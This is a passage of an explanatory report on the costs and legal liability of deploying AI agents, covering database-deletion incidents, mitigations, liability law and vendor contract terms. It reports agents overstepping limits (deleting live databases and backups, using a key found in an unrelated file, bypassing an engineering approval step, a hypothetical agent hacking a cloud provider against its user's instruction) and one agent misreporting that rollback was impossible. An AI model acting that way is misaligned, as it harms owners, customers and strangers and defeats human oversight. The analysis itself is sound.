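These results depend heavily on the inputs. If 10% of the agent's actions were irreversible, which is plausible for one that writes to customers, the second row would rise to $43,800 and exceed the database's figure. The average loss per error would probably fall, though, since most wrong emails are trivial. The retailer should therefore count its own agent's irreversible actions instead of using Anthropic's percentage.

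The formula can also be misleading if errors come in batches. A bad instruction in the prompt might spoil every action the agent takes until someone notices. The agent takes roughly 1,330 actions while the reviewer is off shift, and about 11 of them are irreversible. If those were all spoiled, at $300 each, one night could cost about $3,200, nearly as much as a year of scattered mistakes.

### Two deleted databases

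Coding agents have deleted several live databases, and two of the owners have published detailed accounts. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes losing DataTalks.Club's course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems using a file that records what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again.

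He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across. That file described the live course platform. The agent loaded it and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything in it. Grigorev hadn't noticed the agent loading the file. He let the command run because the agent's explanation sounded logical and he believed only the duplicates would be removed. The command deleted the automatic backups and two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

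Grigorev's students lost the platform for a day in the middle of a course. He paid for faster support during the emergency, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Before the outage, he had put both projects on one set of systems to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He accepts the blame and says he relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them.

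*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) is Jer Crane's account of an incident at his company, PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway, using a key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key only to manage web addresses. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

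On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by Monday 27 April. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms, and neither Crane's post nor Railway's account mentions any payment to them.

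Kaya and colleagues point out that in both cases the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. The same was true in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the database of an application SaaStr's founder was building. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. An agent's statements about what it can undo are evidently no more reliable than the rest of its output.

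Other owners have been less lucky. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's forum, denseflux reports that an agent connected new software to the wrong database and overwrote the contents. The user was on a cheap plan without backups. Railway's automated reply said the company doesn't restore data after user-initiated actions, so the user faced hours or days of typing. Another customer, who had deleted data from inside a database, asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS received. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres* explained that Railway's safeguards cover deleted storage volumes and that this was a very different situation. A deployer therefore shouldn't count rescues by its provider in the share it expects to recover.

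### Buying time and keeping copies

Some researchers have tried to build undo into the agent's own software. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that records its actions so that a separate agent can reverse them if the job goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents, found only 27 with any way to roll back, and even fewer that could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Deployers mostly have to rely on delays, trial runs, staged release and separate backups.

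A delay gives someone time to cancel an action that would otherwise be final. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, but requests sent directly from a program took effect at once, and the agent at PocketOS used that route. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since applied the 48 hours to both. Delaying deletions costs little more than two days of storage, because people are rarely in a hurry for data to disappear. Delaying refunds is harder on customers, who have to wait for their money when some of them have rent to pay. Any delay helps only if someone checks before it ends. If nobody at the retailer works weekends, a deletion that the agent requests on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening.

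A trial run shows what an action would do before the agent does it. Terraform can list its planned changes without making them, and Grigorev now reads every such plan and runs the commands himself. This takes him time on every change and loses some of the convenience he used an agent for. A trial run also can't show how people will react, so it might catch a deletion of 50,000 records but not an email that a customer will misunderstand. Deployers can also require human approval for individual actions, but they soon reach the limit of how many a person can review. One rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested on recorded runs would have produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

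With staged release, the deployer gives the agent a small share of the work and increases it if all goes well, so most of the benefit arrives later. If the retailer starts with 5% of its volume, the agent takes 100 actions a day and, at one error in 500, makes a mistake about every five days. Staff would soon learn about common faults while few customers were affected. But fewer than one action a day is irreversible, so an irreversible error would take about 625 days to appear on average. A successful month is therefore almost no evidence that the agent avoids irreversible errors, which matter most.

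Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them as well. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, ran 22 scripted mistakes on four types of database and recovered every protected row with the minimum backups that the vendors recommend. When they let AI agents work on databases without such backups, more than half of the trials with permanent losses lost only a spare copy of the orders table, which the agents had deleted while tidying up or freeing space. Restricting the agents' permissions protected that copy, but on several databases it did little to protect the original records, because an agent that is allowed to delete individual rows can still delete the wrong ones.

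Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't control. Every night an automatic process takes 20 to 30 minutes to build a fresh database from the latest backup, then checks that the database works. He pays for the extra storage and had to build the process himself. If a similar arrangement let the retailer recover 90% of a database loss, the expected cost would fall from $10,000 to $1,000 a year, so the arrangement would be worth up to $9,000 a year. However, customers' details could leak from any of the extra copies.

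### When payment comes too late

A payment from the retailer to a customer doesn't increase the share recovered in the loss formula. It moves the loss to the retailer, which is fairer, but the total stays the same. If nobody can restore what was lost, the total can be reduced only before the mistake, by having the agent take fewer such actions, make fewer errors or do less harm with each one.

Making a firm pay for harm afterwards can also help prevent it, because a firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care. This works reasonably well for the database, since a retailer that expects to bear most of a $2 million loss has good reason to buy a backup. But it depends on the victim discovering the harm and being able to trace it to the firm, the firm being able to afford the payment, and the payment matching what the victim lost.

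These assumptions often fail when the loss is final. Suppose a woman has moved to escape a violent former partner, and he gets her new address from the agent by posing as a friend who sent her a present. She may have to move again, and she may be attacked before she can. A court could award her the cost of moving and something for distress, but she would probably never have agreed to give up her address for that amount. If she doesn't find out how he got it, the retailer pays nothing. In either case the retailer expects to lose less than she does, so it will spend too little on protecting her.

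The retailer can prevent this by giving the agent no access to other people's addresses, as in the permissions suggested earlier. Then the agent can't disclose them, even by mistake. But a member of staff must handle any question about where a present is going, and some customers will have to wait until morning for an answer.

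## Working out who is liable under the law

The woman whose address the agent gave away can recover money only if someone is legally liable to her. A court would usually consider four questions in turn: whether the agent's act was legally the deployer's own, whether someone was careless, whether the product was defective, and whether a statute forbade what happened. A claimant who fails on one may still succeed on another. The questions differ mainly in what she has to prove, and the companies she is suing hold most of the evidence.

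### Was the act the deployer's own?

Agency law governs people who act for others. A guide on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, lists three ways an agent can bind the person it acts for, called the principal. The principal may have given permission, in words or by repeatedly letting the agent do the same kind of task. The principal may have led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission, which lawyers call apparent authority. Or the principal may have knowingly kept the benefit of an act it never permitted.

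Software is not an agent in this sense, because American law requires an agent to consent to the arrangement and software can't legally consent. According to the guide, courts are likely to ask instead whether the company that deployed the software authorised the conduct. Suppose the retailer's AI agent promises a customer a $600 refund that company policy rules out. She can argue that the retailer put the AI agent on its website to answer questions like hers, so she had good reason to believe it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reached a similar result more simply, by treating the chatbot as part of the website.

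Agency law may also make the supplier of an AI system directly liable to the people affected by decisions the system makes for customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in Northern California, a job applicant sued Workday, whose AI tools screen applicants for employers. The court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, but did not decide at that stage whether the tools discriminated. The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a company that has money and can appear in court.

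Legislators have largely settled the matter for contracts. The newsletter profhoffman points to section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. It lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they agreed. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". So if the retailer's agent orders 5,000 boxes from a supplier's agent, the retailer has probably bought them. The rule doesn't help the woman whose address leaked, because she never made a contract with anyone.

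It is harder to decide whether a contract should stand when a program made it on absurd terms. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore had failed to update its security credentials and lost access to market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he knew of no mistake, and let the trades stand. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised an error.

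Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives how such rules would apply to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that they doubted the majority's test because a programmer's state of mind explains a fixed program fairly well, but an agent built on a language model may make choices its programmer never considered. They also worried that the dissenting judge's test would make commercial deals less certain. But that test seems to fit absurd prices better, since a court wouldn't have to find knowledge in a machine or in a programmer who was thinking about something else.

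Courts can also treat what a system writes as the company's own statement. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house and a German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI overview that began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about another company, and the warning didn't mention the publisher.

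On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it put the material into its own words and order, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research.

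They also considered what recourse the publisher would have if Google won. It couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

The order is interim, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal. German courts can grant such orders without proof of fault, so the judges didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless, and they awarded no damages. Google had also both built and deployed the AI, so the ruling gives little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a retailer and the company that supplied its agent.

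California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is narrow, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault, and the statute doesn't make anyone liable without fault. Even though the retailer couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, the woman would still have to show what the retailer did wrong.

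### Was someone careless?

The law of negligence compensates people for losses caused by someone else's failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the expected standard, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss was not too remote from it.

In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a rough formula. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the retailer's agent gives an address to someone dangerous, and that this would do $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5,000 a year. If having staff answer questions about addresses costs $3,000 a year, the retailer was careless to leave those questions to the agent.

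L covers everything the victim stands to lose, not only what the retailer expects to pay. Nobody knows the real probability of harm, so courts are more likely to look at how the company chose, tested and monitored the agent and how it responded to incidents. According to the guide on Mondaq, this standard is likely to rise as good practice spreads, so a level of supervision that seems reasonable in 2026 may look negligent a few years later.

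Defendants will often argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. IMDA's group thought this would help them less than it appears, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent might not expect it to steal from other users' accounts, but can expect that it might lose people money.

Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so whoever gives an agent more freedom accepts the risk. In one example from the discussions, an agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. A company that has heard of such cases can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable. But taken literally, the argument would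 make every imaginable harm foreseeable, and the foreseeability test would no longer exclude anything. The group accepted that more general agents may one day cause types of harm that nobody could have anticipated.

Proof may be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. The woman would have to find out whether the disclosure came from the model's training, the supplier's software, the retailer's permissions or the way her former partner phrased his request. Several of IMDA's members doubted that an ordinary claimant could show this, since the relevant code is secret and nobody can say how much training data would have been enough. Others replied that courts already deal with complicated evidence and shared fault. Both views may be right, because court methods that work between two companies with experts can be useless to someone with a $5,000 claim.

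### Was the product defective?

Product liability focuses on the product sold rather than the defendant's conduct. In the United States, a claimant might argue that an agent's design was defective because a safer design, such as one that required approval for high-stakes actions, was feasible. She might also argue that the supplier failed to warn customers about a known weakness. These arguments overlap with negligence, since a court must still decide what a reasonable design or warning would have been.

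Traditional product law developed around physical goods, and courts are still deciding how far it applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed based partly on allegations about the product's design and human-like features. According to Jones Walker's article, the court did this without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. The ruling came before any trial, so it didn't establish that the design was defective or had caused the death.

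The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the previous rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date, and claimants will sue under those laws.

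The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Only individuals can claim, so the car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS could not have used it. The woman could claim if her former partner injured her and she could link the injury to a defect, but the breach of her privacy would not be enough by itself. She would claim against the manufacturer, and normally could not claim against the retailer under the directive.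 She might need a negligence or data protection claim against the retailer for harm the directive doesn't cover.

Singapore's product liability rules are narrower still and do not cover losses from AI. IMDA's group also discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts developed the case into a rule making landowners liable without fault when something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members thought an agent that exceeds its instructions resembled the escaping water, while others objected to classing agents as dangerous things. A single classification for all agents would probably be wrong, because a booking assistant is very different from an agent that can break into servers.

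### Did a statute forbid it?

Some AI agents have broken into other people's systems, which computer-misuse laws forbid. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. The requirement of intent makes the Act difficult to apply to agents, because an agent may break in when no person meant it to.

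The leading decision is about who "accesses" a computer. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that the assistant was not allowed in its store. Amazon then sued, and in March 2026 a trial judge granted it a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided.

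On 4 August a federal appeals court set the injunction aside. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the statute covers persons and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the court also had to read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Smith added that Amazon's reading might make ordinary shoppers criminally liable as accomplices.

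He limited the decision to the facts before the court. He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant under tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, or whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing a computer. His reasoning could still leave a gap when an agent breaks into a server without being told to. The user may be the one who accessed the server, but she didn't intend to. The company whose servers steered the agent may not have accessed it at all. On this reading, nobody has intentionally broken in, even though someone's server has been harmed.

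### The break-in nobody ordered

IMDA's group tested the law on a similar invented case, the midnight class booking described in the first section. A company called Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a web browser. Y states in its terms that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice, a user, gives the agent access to a document containing her contact and card details, stored with a cloud provider called Z. She tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action, and repeats this instruction with every new task.

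When the agent breaks into Z's servers during maintenance to reach the document, it causes more downtime for Z and makes other customers' files public. Some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Attribution is little help to the victims. If an agent follows instructions, a court can attribute its actions to the person who gave them. Alice's agent did the opposite of what she had asked, so her intentions explain the booking but not the break-in. Electronic-contract law might make her pay for the class, but Z and its other customers weren't parties to that contract.

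To win a negligence claim, the victims would first have to show that Y or the model's developer owed them a duty of care. The group thought harm to the victims was foreseeable but doubted that the relationship was close enough, since a similar duty might then be owed to everyone in the world. However, companies that sell agents intend them to be used at scale, and people already expect such companies to fix security flaws that could hurt strangers.

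The group then asked what each party could have done. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed where this training tended to fail. The browser tool had worked as intended, but its maker could be faulted for not blocking a site known to be harmful. Y could have tested the whole agent and built in human oversight. Alice had to behave like a reasonable non-technical user, and she had already asked for more caution than most users would. The group assumed that Z had followed industry-standard security practice. The customers whose files leaked could only have stored them elsewhere.

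The agent's written reasoning helps Alice, because it suggests that the agent would have ignored a more careful instruction too. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, so a court should be wary of treating it as proof of why the agent acted as it did.

Y looks the most exposed to liability. Alice could only ask the agent to seek approval, while Y could have built an approval step that the agent could not skip. If Y sold a general-purpose agent without one, the victims could argue that it left out an obvious precaution. That argument would be much harder to make if Y had included such a step and the agent defeated it. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if every party took reasonable care. In that case, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and its customers.

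Computer-misuse law also fits the break-in badly, because no person intended it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They propose five factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The table takes the factors from Jones Walker's summary and applies them to Alice's agent.

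| Factor | What a court would consider | Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The gap between what a person directed and what the system did | Very wide: a booking became a break-in |
| Goal persistence | Whether it kept pursuing its aim past obstacles | Yes, despite the maintenance and Alice's instruction |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its makers designed it to win trust | Partly: Y sells it as a personal assistant, but warns of surprises |
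| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour | Partly, if the written reasoning is accurate |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | Everyday use, though with access to card details |

The factors would probably support treating the break-in as deliberate. Under them, the further an agent departs from its instructions, the stronger the case that its conduct was intentional, which reverses the usual excuse that the agent wasn't following instructions. The opacity factor is different, since an act isn't more deliberate just because nobody can explain it. That factor makes sense only as a way to stop companies from benefiting when they can't explain their own systems.

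No court has to apply the five factors, and they don't determine whose intention it was. Gervais and Nay say the law can attribute an agent's conduct to a developer, a deployer, an integrator or a user. A judge who found the break-in intentional would still have to choose between Y, the developer and Alice. In a criminal case, the result would also be hard to defend, because it would punish someone for an intention they never had.

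### Deployer, developer or both

The case for starting with the deployer is that it decides what the agent does, what it can reach and whether to use it at all. The retailer, unlike the company that trained the model, knows that its database holds strangers' addresses. Customers can find the retailer, and it also receives the benefit of using the agent. *AI and Liability*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), compares agents with staff. It argues that a company should be liable for errors in an AI's summaries, as it is when its human writers make the same errors. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with AI to escape liability for mistakes.

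This comparison is convincing for the retailer's refunds but less so for Alice. She chose the task and granted the access, as an employer would, but she couldn't interview the agent, inspect its training or stop it while she slept. Making the deployer pay first works best when the deployer is a business that could have set narrower permissions.

One argument for starting with the developer is that deployers cannot repair some of a model's faults. If a model tends to ignore instructions when a deadline is close, thousands of companies have the same problem, and the developer can reduce it for all of them. The developer also knows the most about the model's weaknesses and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers by raising its price. Suppose 10,000 firms like the retailer license the same agent and accidents cost $20 million a year in total. The developer could cover this by charging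 each firm another $2,000 a year, about 3% of the retailer's current fee.

But the developer often can't see how its customers use the model, so a careless retailer that grants too much access would pay the same extra $2,000 as a careful one. Developers could charge more for risky uses if they could observe them, though customers may not want to be monitored so closely. And if anyone can download the model, as with open models that run on private computers, the developer may have no customers to charge and no way to withdraw the model.

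Joint liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from either company, and the two companies settle their shares afterwards. It suits outsiders, who have no contract with either company and shouldn't have to investigate the model's training. The choice of liability rule affects how much victims recover when one company can't pay its share. Suppose a leak from the retailer's database leads to valid claims of $2.5 million, and a court assigns 80% of the responsibility to the retailer and 20% to the developer. Neither company is insured. The retailer can pay only its $1.5 million in assets, while the developer can pay any amount.

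| Rule | Retailer pays | Developer pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | $1.5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Each pays only its own share | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Both jointly | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Developer alone | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Under joint liability the victims receive everything, but the developer pays twice its share because its customer can't pay. Developers would respond by raising prices or refusing small customers. IMDA's group also expected disputes over the shares to be slow and technical. One proposal was for the law to name a single company to compensate the victim at once and then recover what it can from the others, but the group didn't agree on which company that should be. It also considered compromises, such as limiting joint liability without fault to high-risk uses or to a fixed amount. The group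 included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in who is held liable, although the paper states that its views don't represent any institution's position.

For outsiders, joint liability seems the best starting point, because under the alternatives a victim's compensation depends on facts about two companies she didn't choose. The argument is weaker for claims between businesses, which can agree beforehand how to split liability and check whether their supplier can pay.

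American senators have proposed dividing liability by statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. The bill would class AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

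A newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals specifically with hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it in early October 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers. The bill is still a proposal, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed further regulation of AI.

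The bill would close part of the gap in Alice's case, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the break-in. It would also make developers easier to hold liable than operators. A developer need only have had reason to know what the agent could do, which the makers of capable coding models can hardly deny. The argument would then be about which safeguards were reasonable. The test for operators is less clear. Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one is aware of, which describes a person better than a program, but MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent. A court would also have to decide whether the operator was Alice, who set the task, or Y, which provides the service. The bill would do little for the woman whose address leaked, because an agent that reveals too much in answer to a stranger's question hasn't hacked anything.

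### Does liability make firms more careful?

Hawley says his bill would give AI companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". The reasoning is plausible, and the retailer's figures illustrate it. On the assumptions in the previous section, irreversible errors cost $3,504 a year. Halving the error rate saves the retailer nothing if it pays for none of these errors, but $1,752 a year if it has to pay for all of them, in which case it should be willing to spend up to that much on the reduction.

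Liability without fault should give companies a reason to test. A company that tests thoroughly would pay as much for each accident as one that doesn't, but it should have fewer accidents. The Business Times overlooks this when it objects that both companies would have the same exposure, which would destroy the incentive to test. The objection is stronger for users. If someone else always pays, Alice has less reason to write careful instructions or notice that something is wrong.

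Evidence of what AI companies do is much weaker than the reasoning. In the Munich case, the publisher complained to Google on 2 February 2026, and eight days later a search still produced a similar overview. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for such searches had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. The complaint and the lawsuit may have prompted it, but the overview might have changed anyway, and a corrected answer about one publisher doesn't show that Google's overviews became more accurate in general. Air Canada's chatbot appeared to be disabled after the airline lost its case, but that might also have happened anyway.

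Amazon warned Perplexity before and after it launched its assistant, but the assistant kept shopping in Amazon's store. Perplexity evidently thought it was within its rights, and the appeals court has so far agreed. A threat of liability is unlikely to change much while companies have good reason to believe they would win.

Liability can also make a company withdraw a useful product instead of improving it. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's AI overviews contained mistakes, and estimates that this comes to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. His figure assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true number is lower, but even a small share of it would mean many potential claims. Schneier thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands, and would welcome Google having to make such errors extremely rare. Google could instead show no overview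 when someone searches for a company and the word "scam". That would protect publishers with little loss to anyone, but the same caution on medical or legal questions might remove many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Better evidence would require comparing similar companies under different rules. AB 316 and the EU directive apply only in some places, but comparing those places with others could miss the laws' effects because large developers often sell the same model everywhere. A stricter rule in California may change what customers in Texas receive, and researchers would then find no difference even if the rule had worked. They would also need a reliable count of accidents, including those whose victims never found out what had harmed them.

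## Reading the contracts and insurance that move the loss

When a court orders the retailer to pay, it will try to share the bill, usually with the company that supplied the agent or with the retailer's insurer. Whether it succeeds depends on contracts it accepted before anything went wrong, often by ticking a box. An auditor should therefore read those contracts alongside the list of the agent's permissions.

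### Clauses that move the money

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which businesses accept when they use its models, contain four kinds of clause that matter here. One is a warranty disclaimer, which withdraws promises about the quality of what a company sells. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise accurate or error-free outputs. If the retailer's supplier uses similar terms, a run of wrong refunds doesn't by itself put the supplier in breach of contract.

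Another clause excludes whole types of loss, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. A liability cap then limits how much can be recovered for other losses. Under Anthropic's cap, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, even if the side at fault was negligent and could have foreseen the loss.

Suppose a fault makes the retailer's agent pay out $90,000 in refunds that the retailer didn't owe, and drives away customers who would have brought in $50,000 of profit. The exclusion prevents the retailer from recovering the $50,000, and the cap limits recovery of the $90,000 to $60,000, a year's fees. The retailer bears the other $80,000. To recover even the $60,000, it must show that the supplier broke a duty that the disclaimer left in place.

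The remaining clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss, usually when an outsider sues. Anthropic promises to defend its customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringes intellectual property. In return, customers promise to cover claims related to data they provided or to uses that break Anthropic's policies. The cap does not apply to either promise.

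Under these terms, the retailer could bear the loss after the agent leaks the woman's address. Her claim doesn't concern intellectual property, so the supplier owes the retailer no indemnity. If she sues the supplier instead, the supplier can ask the retailer to pay for its defence and any judgment, on the ground that her address was in data the retailer provided. The retailer could refuse to the extent that the claim arose from the supplier's own breach of the law or the contract, but the two companies might argue for a long time over how far it did.

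An older edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, since replaced, went further. It required customers to cover claims related to any application they built on OpenAI's services, including lawyers' fees. The current agreement keeps the twelve-month cap, according to a machine-written summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. A clause that ConductAtlas quotes lifts the cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's own bills. A retailer with evidence of gross negligence could therefore recover more than a year's fees, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

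### Why none of this binds a stranger

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. The woman never accepted the supplier's terms, so the $60,000 cap that the retailer agreed to does not limit what she can claim. She can sue the retailer for her whole loss, and the supplier too if she can show that it was careless or sold a defective product. The cap applies only to claims between the two companies.

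The clauses still affect her if the retailer runs out of money. If it has signed away its right to recover the loss from a wealthy supplier, it may not be able to pay her in full.

Unlike outsiders, users usually accept terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on their behalf, and require them to indemnify the company against related claims. Suppose Y, which sold Alice the assistant that broke into a cloud provider's servers, had used the same terms. The cloud provider could sue Y and win, and Y could then ask Alice to pay, even though she had told the assistant to consult her before doing anything sensitive, because the indemnity doesn't depend on whether she was careful.

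A court might refuse to enforce such a promise against a consumer, and Anthropic acknowledges that some places do not allow all of its limits. Alice probably couldn't pay a large claim anyway. The clause may matter more as a threat, since someone who believes she has signed away her rights is less likely to consult a lawyer.

### What the terms have in common

Loyal Agents, a project that advocates for providers to accept defined duties of loyalty and care towards users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. It put all four in the same class because each provider shifted risk to the user without accepting any such duty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. None of the four consumer agreements expressly denied that the provider was the user's legal agent, but the business terms of OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, did.

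A clause denying agency may matter less than it appears to, because courts generally look at how two parties deal with each other rather than at what they call their relationship. An outsider could still argue that a supplier acted as the retailer's agent, as the job applicant argued about Workday.

The caps differ more, although all of them are small compared with the harm an agent can do.

| Terms | Most the customer can recover |
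|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the last 12 months |
| Anthropic, business customers using trial versions | $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| OpenAI, business | Payments from the last 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or the last 6 months' fees, whichever is more |
| Google Gemini, consumer | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more |
| xAI Grok, consumer | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is more |

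Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic and $240 from Google. The second row may matter most to a business. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for trial versions and cap liability at no more than $1,000. New agent features often start as trials, so a deployer that switches one on may lose nearly all of its protection without changing anything else in the contract.

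Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy and excludes liability for consequential losses, and that these providers typically cap damages at a year's fees. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, adds that customers usually bear the risk of what an agent does unless they negotiate hard. It also points out that the familiar warning against relying on a model's output matters much more when the output is an action. A person can read a draft email and decide not to use it, but no longer has that choice if an agent has already sent it.

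OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agent features responsible for what the agents do and share, and for supervising them in proportion to what could go wrong. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to notice and take it up with the bank or payment company. The security company PromptArmor, in *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, reads the terms of Splunk, a business software firm, as making customers cover claims that arise because they failed to supervise an agent. Under such a clause, a customer without an approval step could have to pay for the claims that result. The retailer's single reviewer works eight hours out of 24, so a supplier with a similar clause could argue that any accident at night was the retailer's own fault.

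### Shops, platforms and other people's agents

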